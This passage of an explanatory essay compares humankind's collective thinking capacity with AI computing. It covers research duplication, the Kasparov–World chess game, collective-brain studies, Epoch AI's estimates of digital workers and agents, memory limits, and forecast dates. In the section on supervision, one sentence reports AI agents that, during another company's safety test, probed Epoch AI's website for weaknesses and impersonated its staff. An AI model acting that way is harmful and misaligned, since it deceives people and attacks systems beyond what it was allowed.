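They deliberately chose low values for the return (30%) and the research share (2.2%). With productivity growth of 1.25% a year, λ is at least about 0.5. An earlier estimate from patent data was about 0.2, but they doubted it, partly because patent numbers showed no clear trend for most of the twentieth century.

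If λ were 0.5 at every scale from one researcher to eight billion, eight billion researchers would find new ideas only about 90,000 times as fast as one. If λ were 0.75, they would find them about 27 million times as fast. These figures extrapolate the formula far beyond the data behind it, but they show how sensitive the result is to λ, which economists know only roughly.

Disappointing growth is not enough to show that researchers are duplicating each other's work. *Growth Without Scale Effects* points out that after the Second World War, the rich countries of the OECD put more and more effort into research while their growth rates stagnated or fell. New ideas may simply have become harder to find, which would slow a lone genius as much as a crowd. The model represents this difficulty with φ (phi).

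### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated chess player, played one game over the internet against a World Team that anyone could join. The sides moved on alternate days. Four players aged 14 to 19 coached the World Team by each recommending a move, and the team played the move with the most votes. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) reports that about 5,000 were thought to be voting soon after the start. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had spent more time analysing this game than any other.

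Few participants did much of the analysis. Marko, who edited the team's best contributions, and Haworth estimated that 90 to 95% of voters saw only the coaches' moves. The rest met on a bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people became regular, respected analysts. Irina Krush, one of the coaches, collected the board's findings in a shared tree of possible continuations, which saved people from analysing the same line twice. The voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th.

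Then the team's organisation began to fail. On move 51 the voters rejected the move that Krush and the board wanted, and some people claimed to have stuffed the ballot. The voters went against her again on move 52, and Marko and Haworth thought this vote had probably done the crucial damage. On move 58 her recommendation arrived late because of an email problem.

Later computer analysis gives a different explanation. Programmers have worked out every position with seven or fewer pieces, and their tables show that the World Team still had a draw until its 54th move. Three of the four coaches recommended moves that would have kept the draw. Krush and the bulletin board recommended a losing move, and the voters followed them because they had been right most often.

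Kasparov's win does not mean that 50,000 brains are worth less than one. He was a far better player than nearly all of them, and in 1996 another champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten an internet crowd that had less help. The World Team had coaches, strong grandmasters, chess programs and a bulletin board, and it came close to a draw against the best player alive. Kasparov had help too, from assistants and from reading the team's bulletin board. But the game does show how little of a group's thinking may reach its decision. Thousands of people considered each position, and a vote could use only one of their moves.

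### Why the total may be more than the sum

Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich, who study how culture evolves, think that people achieve more by learning from one another than their separate abilities would suggest. In *Innovation in the collective brain* (2016), they argue that innovations come more from whole societies and their networks, which they call collective brains, than from a talented few. They think how fast a society innovates depends on how many people are in contact, how accurately those people learn from one another and how much they differ.

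*Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* argues that big advances rarely come from someone reasoning out causes, and usually come from luck and from combining existing ideas. Ten ideas make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of ideas. Most combinations are useless, however. Jones illustrates this with a story about the economist George Akerlof, who is said to have responded to a similar calculation by asking how many of the combinations were like chicken ice cream.

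Henrich points to historical evidence in an article in Harvard Magazine (2023). Pacific islands with more people had more sophisticated fishing tools. In Britain, innovation rose after 1840, when the government let anyone post a letter for a penny. Both examples fit the theory, but large islands differ from small ones in other ways, and Britain was already industrialising in 1840.

The economist Michael Kremer made a broader test. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, began with a model in which each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Twice as many people then improve technology at twice the rate. He added the assumption that for most of history technology limited how many people could live. Together these imply that population growth itself speeds up as population rises:

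growth rate of population = constant × population

A population whose growth rate keeps rising grows faster than exponentially, because the rate in exponential growth is constant. Historical estimates roughly fit this pattern. Population grew by less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then until the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from then until 1600. The pattern broke down in the late twentieth century, when growth slowed. Kremer attributed the slowdown to people having fewer children once they are rich enough.

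He also found a natural experiment. When the ice age ended around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut several regions off from one another. If more people means more inventions, the larger regions should have been ahead when Columbus renewed contact. These are Kremer's figures for about 1500:

| Region | People | Land in km² | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 407 million | 84 million | 4.85 |
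| Americas | 14 million | 38 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 200,000 | 7.7 million | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 1,200 to 5,000 | 68,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

Kremer ranked the regions' technology in the same order as their land area, and put the probability of a chance match at 1 in 24. Tasmanians had even lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, a much smaller island nearby, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

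Four regions is a small sample, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate. Tasmania wasn't clearly less densely populated than Australia, which Kremer attributed to Australia's deserts. The ranking fits his theory well but can't rule out other explanations.

In Kremer's simplest model, inventions are exactly proportional to population, so a population is no more inventive than the sum of its members. The extra benefit comes after an idea is invented, because any number of people can use it at once. When he estimated the exponent on population from the data, he got values between 0.9 and 1.4, depending on the years and the method, and advised taking them "with a grain of salt". Values above 1 would mean that people become more inventive when there are more of them.

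These results needn't contradict the duplication that Jones and Williams described. They studied the effect of an economy putting more effort into research at a given moment, while Kremer studied thousands of years, over which a larger population has time to specialise and spread what it learns.

### How groups are connected

A group may invent more advanced things when only some of its members are in contact at a time. Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd tested this with groups of six people who tried to invent chemical compounds on a computer, where the more advanced compounds built on simpler ones. *Collective minds* describes two versions of their experiment. In one, all six worked together throughout. In the other, they worked in three pairs that exchanged members twice, and these groups reached more advanced compounds.

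The likely reason is that people who can all see one another's work settle on the same approach. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* reports that experimental groups which built up knowledge separately and then pooled it made successful combinations that fully connected groups never did. Similarly, in the computer simulations in *Cultural selection shapes network structure*, better-connected populations became more skilled but kept a narrower range of skills, with a sudden change at an average of about five contacts per individual.

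The quality of contact matters as well. In an earlier experiment by Derex and Boyd, *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, some players could see which resources others had combined to make an item, so they could easily make it themselves. Others had to guess the missing steps. How much the players could see strongly affected how much knowledge their groups accumulated. But these were small groups solving puzzles for an afternoon, and the result may not carry over to a whole species. In 2021, *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution* said it was still unclear how the pattern of connections affects the pace of cultural progress.

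The psychologist Anita Woolley and her colleagues compared groups of similar size in a study published in Science in 2010. They gave 699 people, working in groups of two to five, a range of tasks such as brainstorming and solving visual puzzles. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single statistical factor accounted for more than 40% of the variation in scores. This factor was only weakly related to the members' average intelligence. Groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions and took turns speaking.

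Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta couldn't reproduce this in three studies with 312 people, published in 2017. They found that individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and that turn-taking didn't help. That same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the original data together with other studies and found little support for a general factor. Woolley and others replied in 2021 with an analysis of 1,356 groups. The factor did appear there, and the way members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did.

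The dispute matters less here than it may seem to, because a factor of this kind only ranks groups against each other, as an IQ test ranks people. It can't show whether five people together achieve more than five times as much as one.

### Three imaginary populations

Imagine three replacements for humankind, each of which performs exactly as many operations per second as humankind does now.

Suppose first that everyone on Earth is a copy of one capable dentist. The copies could treat eight billion patients as well as the original could treat one, so adding up their brains correctly measures their capacity for dentistry. They could also retrain as farmers and engineers, and their different experiences would gradually make them less alike. But they might all fail at a problem the original could never have solved, and copies given the same puzzle would mostly try the same ideas. In Jones's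 model, λ would start out close to zero.

Now suppose that eight billion different people can't communicate, even by watching one another, and that something keeps them fed. Everyone has to start from nothing. The luckiest and cleverest might discover how to make fire or a simple trap, but their discoveries would die with them, and no one could become a dentist. They would also lack the knowledge that a group has but no single member does, which *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* discusses. The sum of their brains would be the same as ours, but their technology would probably never reach the level of the Tasmanians'.

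The last case is a single mind that runs eight billion times faster than a human one. It does a year of human thought in four milliseconds. It never waits for a colleague, and Amdahl's law doesn't limit it, because the steps that have to follow one another also run eight billion times faster. It could be far better than humankind at a long mathematical proof. But if it has only one person's memory, it can't hold what eight billion people know, and waiting a day for a bacterial culture to grow would feel like 22 million years. With only one pair of hands, it also couldn't do all of humankind's physical work, such as dentistry.

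### What a total can still measure

N × X therefore measures how much separate thinking humankind can do at once, provided that one person can do each task alone. For jobs like cooking, driving or marking homework, this is close to what people would mean by the "capacity of the species". Operations per second don't determine humankind's capacity to solve a shared problem, such as curing a disease. A forecaster would have to name the problem and account for how people are organised to solve it, for example by comparing machines with the rate at which the world's researchers make progress on it today.

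Totals for machines have the same weakness. Amdahl was writing about processors, and a total in H100-equivalents adds up chips that belong to different companies and run unrelated jobs. Many copies of one AI model also resemble the eight billion dentists, since they share the same training and many of the same blind spots. But chips can exchange data much faster than people can talk, and engineers can copy everything one model has learned to any number of machines without error, while people need years to teach one another a profession.

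Equal totals would still mean equal output if duplication reduced the output of people and machines equally, but it might not. Suppose that a machine with the computing power of one brain does research as well as one person, but that λ is 0.75 for people and 0.5 for machines. Machines would then need about 90,000 times humankind's total to match its research. If their total tripled every year, they would get there more than ten years after the species threshold. If the exponents were swapped, machines would match humankind's research with about four million brains' worth of computing, long before they reached the threshold.

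## Counting work done instead of operations

A forecaster who cares about what machines accomplish can try to count their work directly. For language models, the most convenient unit is the token, a piece of text, often part of a word, that the model reads or writes in one step. Three English words make about four tokens. The forecaster can convert tokens into hours of human thought or into the number of tasks a model could finish with them. Another option is to count how many agents could run at once. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a web browser. With any of these counts, the forecaster doesn't have to estimate the FLOP/s of a brain but does have to estimate how much work a person does in the same unit, which is about as hard.

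### Seven million digital workers

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy with its existing hardware. The estimate covers only tasks that AI models could already do and uses GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, as its example.

Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI had 1.1 million H100-equivalents. It assumed that about 44% of them, or 480,000, were used for inference (running finished models rather than training new ones). Chips rarely reach their rated speed during inference, so Epoch AI assumed they ran at 5% to 30% of it. That comes to about 10^25 FLOP a day.

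A model performs about two operations per token for each parameter it uses, parameters being the numbers it learned in training. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-5. Epoch AI guessed that it uses 50 to 300 billion parameters at a time, so that a token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP:

10^25 FLOP per day / (1 to 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token) = about 17 to 100 trillion tokens per day

Epoch AI also estimated the number of tokens from usage. ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens, and adding a quarter for companies that build GPT-5 into their own software brings the total to 20 trillion. Combining the two approaches gave a median estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day.

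To check this, Epoch AI pointed out that Google's models had reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, more than 30 trillion a day. The check is weaker than it looks because, according to Epoch AI's later article *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Google's totals very likely include the tokens its models read as well as those they write.

Epoch AI used a thinking speed of 380 words per minute, since people think far more than they say or write. That is about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, and dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives roughly 80 million workers. But this assumes that a token from GPT-5 achieves as much as a token of human thought.

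The other conversion avoids that assumption. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, knows how long a skilled person takes to do certain software tasks. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of work corresponds to 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives the equivalent of 2.4 to 24 million workers.

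Epoch AI combined the two conversions into a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing the same 10^25 FLOP a day by Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s for a brain gives about 100,000. Epoch AI called this 500 times smaller than its own estimate, though the two figures differ by a factor of about 70. Part of the gap comes from working hours, because the brain calculation uses a 24-hour day and Epoch AI's estimate uses an eight-hour one. With eight hours for both, the brain method gives about 350,000 workers, just below the low end of Epoch AI's interval.

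### How many tokens make a worker

Others had made similar calculations. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, assumed that OpenAI could run GPT-4 on the same chips that had trained it, whose combined speed he put at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At 10^12 FLOP per token, the chips could produce 3 million tokens per second. He assumed that a person produces ten tokens per second, which gave 300,000 copies of GPT-4 working at human speed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, assumed only 100 tokens per minute for a person in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected companies would eventually run perhaps 100 million human-equivalents.

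Davidson's starting point is probably too low for a model that could do any job, because the model's owner could earn money with every extra copy and would have reason to rent other companies' chips. Epoch AI avoided this problem by counting the hardware that OpenAI used for inference.

The rate of tokens per person makes a larger difference. This is how many workers Epoch AI's 19 trillion tokens a day amount to at various rates, with an eight-hour day throughout:

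| Measure of one person's output | Tokens per working day | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Typing, 52 words per minute | 33,000 | 570 million |
| Aschenbrenner's 100 tokens per minute | 48,000 | 400 million |
| Reading, 238 words per minute | 150,000 | 125 million |
| Epoch AI's thinking speed, 380 words per minute | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Davidson's ten tokens per second | 290,000 | 66 million |
| METR's software tasks | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |

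The same machines producing the same text are equivalent to anywhere from 2.4 million to 570 million people, depending on the rate used. The last row deserves the most weight, because it compares what a model and a person each need to finish the same work. But it covers only software, and a different kind of task could give a very different rate. Epoch AI gives the example of translation, for which GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person would if their thinking time were converted into tokens.

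Hours of thought give an even stranger result when the comparison is with all of humankind. At 380 words per minute, a person thinks roughly 8.4 tokens per second, so the 5.3 billion people awake at any moment think roughly 45 billion tokens per second. *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates how much Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could write if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a model that anyone can download. These chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. They could write 20 billion tokens per second with requests of 8,000 tokens, which is 44% of humankind's rate, but only 500 million, or 1%, with requests of 128,000 tokens. Hardly anyone would accept that those chips could do nearly half of humankind's thinking, or that they lose almost all of this ability when given longer documents.

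### Counting agents that run at once

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarises a newer estimate by Epoch AI that counts agents. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model like those behind the programming assistants Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. Epoch AI projected how much high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip) manufacturers will ship from 2025 through 2027. It then worked out how many GB300 chips that memory could equip and multiplied the number of chips by the number of agents one chip can run.

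For the most capable models, the result is 33 to 171 million agents running at once, according to the listing in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion.

An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times as long as a person with a 40-hour job. Measured by hours worked, the agents running the most capable models would therefore match 140 to 700 million full-time employees, or 4% to 20% of the world's 3.6 billion workers and job-seekers. Agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro would match 8 billion, more than twice the world's labour force. If Altman had meant hours worked by any model, the chips could be ready a year before his date.

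These figures show what the hardware could do if it were used only to run agents. Companies also need chips to train models and run experiments, and building data centres takes time. When Li and Bye estimated revenue, they conservatively assumed that only 20% of the computing would serve paying customers. At that share, the number of agents using the most capable models falls to between 7 and 34 million.

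Counting agents also leaves out how fast they work. The 01.me blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) starts from 6.8 million digital employees and multiplies their output of code and documents by 10 to 100, which makes them equivalent to 68 to 680 million people. It doesn't apply this multiplier to work in desktop programs, where an agent has to click through menus and wait for windows to load. On OSWorld, a test of such work, the best agent it cites had a success rate of 72.7%, compared with 72.4% for people, but agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

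Operators can partly trade the number of AI copies they run for the speed of each copy. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that at the end of 2027 a leading company would use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. That is equivalent to about 50 million people thinking at normal speed. Like the imaginary mind that runs eight billion times faster than a human one, these copies would do well at long proofs but gain little from their speed in work that consists mostly of waiting.

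### Why memory runs out before arithmetic

Epoch AI counted memory partly because it is in short supply. An Epoch AI study of the supply chain found that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2025, by value, but only about 12% of the advanced logic. Factories could make many more processors than there is memory to go with them.

Memory also limits how many agents each finished chip can run. A model first processes all the tokens in a request in parallel and stores intermediate results for each one in the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. It then generates its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the processors have to fetch the model's parameters from memory, along with the cache for the whole conversation so far.

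Epoch AI worked through an example with Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. The model has a trillion parameters at half a byte each, or 500 gigabytes in total. The rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes per second, so fetching the parameters once takes 0.87 milliseconds. If the rack serves a single conversation, it can write only about 1,150 tokens per second, and the processors are idle most of the time.

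One fetch of the parameters can serve many conversations, though. With about 870 running together, the rack could in theory write about 670,000 tokens per second, and beyond that arithmetic becomes the limit. Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 test runs and assumed that real systems reach only 65% of the rated arithmetic speed and 30% of the rated memory speed.

Conversations can share the parameters but usually not the cache, because each has its own text. In this example, the cache takes up 0.28 gigabytes for 8,000 tokens and 4.5 gigabytes for 128,000. A rack of the newer GB300 chips has 20.7 terabytes of memory. After storing the parameters, it can hold about 4,500 conversations of 128,000 tokens, or 62 per chip, and a faster processor wouldn't increase that number. For each new token in one of these conversations, the rack also has to fetch that conversation's 4.5-gigabyte cache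 again.

Agents have especially long conversations because at each step they go back to their instructions, the files they have opened and the results of earlier steps. More than 85% of the tokens that agents use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, come from cached text. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* takes this figure from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns part of OpenRouter. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced a test built from long programming sessions in which the cached share is above 95%.

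The cache takes up memory, but without it the chips would have to process all that text again at every step. Arithmetic could then be the limit, because each token has to be compared with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, where the model reads each request from scratch, this growth is part of the reason why requests 16 times as long cut output by a factor of 40.

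### A different unit gives a different growth rate

An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so each counts as one H100-equivalent. But the H200 has 76% more memory, as Epoch AI notes in its account of memory shipments, so it can run more agents at once. A stock measured in H100-equivalents leaves out this difference, and the gap grows each year if designers improve memory faster than arithmetic.

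In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests from agents a chip can serve at once. Each request in its standard workload has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. The index accounts for the size and speed of the memory, the connections between chips and the precision of the arithmetic.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to all the AI chips sold so far. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, with a 90% interval from 4.2 to 5.1. The peak speed of the same chips in 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold.

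The choice of unit therefore affects the growth rate as well as the starting level. Computing power that grows 4.6-fold a year doubles in about five and a half months, while at 2.6-fold a year it takes almost nine. If machines need to grow another thousandfold to reach a threshold, they would take about four and a half years at the faster rate and more than seven at the slower one. An error in the growth rate shifts the estimated date more the further away the threshold is, whereas an error in the starting level shifts it by a fixed amount.

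Most of the difference comes from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300. They provide 73% of the estimated capacity for agents and 50% of the peak arithmetic. By the index, one GB300 can do the work of eight H200s. Nvidia claims a larger advantage, up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt, based on a test with DeepSeek V4 Pro at a demanding response speed. This figure is the seller's best case, and it compares the chips by electricity used instead of one for one.

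Epoch AI doesn't expect growth to stay this fast. The step from H200 to GB300 was unusually large, and the next one, to Nvidia's VR200, should raise capacity per chip by a factor of only about 2.2. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier, and when additions grow more slowly than the total, the total's growth eventually slows too. In a test with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 handled only about half the load that the index predicted. This shortfall affects the estimated number of agents, but it affects the growth rate only if it changes from one generation of chips to the next.

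*Is a compute crunch coming?* had measured growth differently, at 3.4-fold a year for arithmetic and 4.1-fold for memory speed. It concluded that capacity at a fixed model size would grow about 3.4-fold a year, because the slower-growing resource eventually becomes the limit. For a long forecast, 3.4 seems a safer basis than 4.6.

None of these rates includes improvements in the models themselves. Epoch AI also found that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. Some of that drop comes from better hardware, so multiplying it by the growth in hardware would count that part twice. But if much of the drop comes from models that need less computing for the same work, the number of digital workers could grow considerably faster than the number of chips.

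### Whether tokens measure thought

A model uses much less computing to read a token from its cache than to write one, and a small model uses far less computing to write a token than a large one does. Many published totals add all these tokens together. In logs from one call-centre consultancy, which Tom's Hardware also quotes, 96% of the text its programming agents took in was old conversation. Counting this as thinking would be a mistake, like crediting an office worker with a new page of work every time she glanced back at her notes.

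Counting only the tokens that models write doesn't solve the problem. *Is a compute crunch coming?* reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, and estimates from this that models wrote about a million tokens per employee per day. If 240,000 tokens equal one person's working day, every employee had the equivalent of four digital colleagues, or 340,000 extra people across Meta. At the rates from METR's tasks, each employee had between an eighth of a colleague and slightly more than one. The lower figures are easier to believe, but even they assume that the tokens went into useful work.

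Epoch AI didn't know how many human tokens equal one from GPT-5, so it combined the two conversions to reach its estimate of 7 million and reported a very wide interval. That is a fair way to present the uncertainty, but averaging doesn't make the one-to-one rate any more plausible. Anyone who rejects that rate should expect the true number to be in the lower part of the interval.

### A million copies of a worker who can't do the job

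Suppose that a model has a chance p of solving a problem each time it tries. If n copies try independently, then

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1%, five hundred copies have a 99% chance of at least one success. More copies can therefore make up for low ability, but not for a complete lack of it, since even a billion copies have no chance when p = 0.

In practice, making many attempts often can't make up for low ability either. The formula assumes the attempts are independent, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Someone also has to recognise the right answer among five hundred, which is easy if a computer can check them, as with proofs or programs, but hard if they are business plans.

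Missing abilities matter even when a model can do most of a job. By Amdahl's reasoning, if agents can take over 90% of the hours in a job and a person has to do the rest, each person can do at most ten times as much work, however many agents are available.

In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead its index of general capabilities. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, according to the summary in its *Our latest work*. One organisation's tasks can't represent the whole economy, but the estimate of up to 171 million agents is based on models of this kind, and running more of them wouldn't have changed the result.

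Epoch AI anticipated this objection. It wrote that OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million people, and that there are many tasks that models can't do however much computing they use. But it argued that the count will mean more as models learn to do more tasks. The count might then even be a lower bound on AI's economic impact, it argued, because models will also do things that no person could.

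It gave two reasons why having so many digital workers might itself lead to new abilities. Millions of copies could learn from their work and share what each had learned, so they might acquire missing skills very quickly. They could also work on AI research. Epoch AI put the combined staff of the leading AI companies at about 10,000, so even a small fraction of 7 million digital workers would outnumber that staff.

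Both arguments depend on the models already having certain abilities. Copies can share lessons only if they can learn from experience, and they can speed up research only if they can do research. Even then, having many copies may help less than expected. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argued that the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining work might limit the progress of millions of virtual researchers, as it does for people.

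### Mistakes and supervision

A worker who finishes most tasks but sometimes fails without noticing needs someone to check the results. Suppose a person needs six minutes to check an hour of an agent's work. Agents working as many hours as 140 million employees, the bottom of Li and Bye's range, would then need 14 million full-time checkers. If employers couldn't find that many, some agents would stand idle or some work would go unchecked.

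Unchecked work can do damage. Epoch AI reported that in October 2026, AI agents probed its website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff during a safety test run by another company. The agents got no private data. A count of agents would still include those copies as capacity.

Epoch AI responds to doubts about the usefulness of digital workers mainly by pointing to their cost. A software engineer who spends an hour on a bug earns $50 to $100 for it, while GPT-5 could do the same task for $1 to $10. This leaves room for failed attempts, but checking them can use up much of the saving. Suppose an engineer who earns $75 an hour would need an hour to fix a bug, and a model costs $5 per attempt and succeeds half the time. If the engineer needs 15 minutes to check each attempt, a working fix from the model costs about $48 on average, which is only about a third less than the engineer's $75.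 If a computer can do the checking, most of the original saving remains.

### Quoting a number of workers

The phrase "seven million digital workers" is memorable but easy to misread, because it leaves out the estimate's uncertainty and assumptions. It suggests a company with more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, which has 2.1 million employees. Epoch AI called its calculation speculative, and the top of its interval is about 750 times the bottom. The estimate also depends on GPT-5's unpublished size and covers only tasks that the model could already do.

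Anyone who repeats such a number should at least say which model it is based on and which tasks that model can do. The number also depends on the hours worked, because an agent that runs all week counts as 4.2 people with 40-hour jobs. For the hardware shipped through 2027, Epoch AI's figures range from 33 million agents running a leading model to a cheaper model working the hours of 8 billion full-time workers, all based on the same projection of memory.

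Capacity also doesn't guarantee use. In May 2026, Epoch AI thought a shortage was likely because demand for tokens seemed to be growing about tenfold a year and supply only 3.4-fold. In October, Li and Bye warned of a possible glut. At current prices, the planned hardware would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, while the leading developers' annual revenue would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if their recent fivefold annual growth continued. But prices have been falling fast, so current prices are a doubtful guide. At lower prices, the same agents would bring in less money, but people might give them more work.

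## How close machine computing is under each measure

A forecaster can use an estimate of one brain's computing power, a world population of about 8.2 billion and figures for the world's AI chips to calculate when machines will reach the species threshold. Estimates of machine computing power are much less uncertain than those for a brain, but they also depend on what is counted.

### The world's stock of AI chips

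In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put all the AI chips sold so far at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, using Nvidia sales data that ended in October 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* gave a total of roughly 20 million for the end of 2025.

Chip companies rarely publish exact sales, so Epoch AI estimates those of Nvidia, the largest seller, by dividing its revenue by estimated prices. Nvidia's chief executive said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next one, Blackwell, excluding sales to China. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives model estimates of 4.3 million and 2.54 million for the same shipments. For most chips, the top of Epoch AI's 90% interval is about twice the bottom.

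The quarterly sales listed by Epoch AI add up to about 12.6 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025. The stock's peak speed grew 2.6-fold over the next year, which gives a rough figure of 33 million for mid-2026. The calculations below start from the published total of 20 million, but starting from 33 million half a year later would give almost the same dates.

These totals cover chips delivered to customers, and installing them takes time. Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. The totals also leave out phones, laptops and Nvidia's gaming chips, but they include many chips used for tasks most people wouldn't call thinking, such as choosing what to show on Instagram. The five AI developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's total.

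The stock's total speed in FLOP/s depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. At 16 bits it performs about half as many, so 20 million H100-equivalents provide about 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s at 16 bits or 4 × 10^22 at 8 bits. The figures below use 16 bits, but the 8-bit figure is fairer if Carlsmith was right that 8-bit arithmetic is precise enough to imitate synapses.

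The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, doubling every nine months. If quarterly sales keep growing at a constant rate, the total stock of computing power will eventually grow at the same rate. The stock's growth is already close to that, at 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, more than the roughly 1.6 million in Epoch AI's table for all the chips sold in 2022 and 2023.

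### The shortfall and the date

If a brain is worth 10^15 FLOP/s, the calculation is:

threshold = 8.2 × 10^9 people × 10^15 FLOP/s = 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP/s

shortfall = 8.2 × 10^24 / (2 × 10^22) = 410

doublings needed = log2(410) = 8.7

At nine months per doubling, that takes six and a half years from the end of 2025. Here are the results for the range of brain estimates:

| FLOP/s per brain | People matched at the end of 2025 | Shortfall | Doublings needed | Date reached |
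|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2 billion | 4.1-fold | 2.0 | mid-2027 |
| 10^14 | 200 million | 41-fold | 5.4 | start of 2030 |
| 10^15 | 20 million | 410-fold | 8.7 | mid-2032 |
| 10^16 | 2 million | 4,100-fold | 12.0 | start of 2035 |
| 10^17 | 200,000 | 41,000-fold | 15.3 | mid-2037 |

With the January figure of 15 million H100-equivalents as the starting point, the shortfalls would range from about 5.5-fold to 55,000-fold, and every date would be about four months later.

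At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, machines reach the threshold when there is one H100-equivalent for every living person. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 8.2 billion of them would need up to about 5,700 gigawatts. The world generates about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average, and all human brains together use about 160. The constant doubling time in the table therefore assumes that chips will become much more efficient by 2032.

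By the end of 2028, Altman's date, four doublings would bring the stock to 320 million H100-equivalents, or about 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s per living person. Measured in operations, Altman's claim holds only if a brain is equivalent to no more than that (or 8 × 10^13, counting 8-bit operations). This is within Carlsmith's range but well below his central estimate of 10^15, which would leave machines short by a factor of 26.

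### What an error in the estimate costs

Every row of the table is ten times harder to reach than the one above it, yet the date moves by the same two and a half years each time. If a forecaster's brain estimate is too low by a factor k, the threshold takes longer to reach by

delay = d × log2(k)

where d is the doubling time. A factor of two costs one doubling time, or nine months here, and a factor of ten costs 3.3 doubling times, or two and a half years. An error of a hundredfold costs five years, only twice as much as an error of tenfold.

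The rule works for any number that multiplies or divides the shortfall, so it also gives the effect of decisions about what to count:

- Counting only the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents that were running at the end of 2025 delays every date by three to seven months.
- Counting 8-bit operations brings every date forward by nine months.
- If chips run at 30% of their rated speed and brains at all of theirs, the delay is about 16 months.
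- Suppose that there are five billion phones in use, each capable of 10^12 FLOP/s. Including them would add a quarter to the stock and bring the dates forward by about three months, or less for the later ones, because AI chips are multiplying faster than phones.

The brain estimate matters more than any of these choices, moving the date by ten years across the table. But the rule assumes a constant doubling time, and the longer that time is, the more each error shifts the date. At a doubling time of 18 months, for example, a tenfold error would shift it by five years.

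### Dates for measures of output

The rule can also apply to what people and machines produce. The next table uses the same nine-month doubling time and the conversions from the earlier sections. The first four rows use Epoch AI's estimate of how much text the GB200 and GB300 chips could generate running Kimi K2.6. In the rows measured in bits, each token of about four characters counts as four bits.

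| What is counted | Humankind | AI chips at the end of 2025 | Shortfall | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
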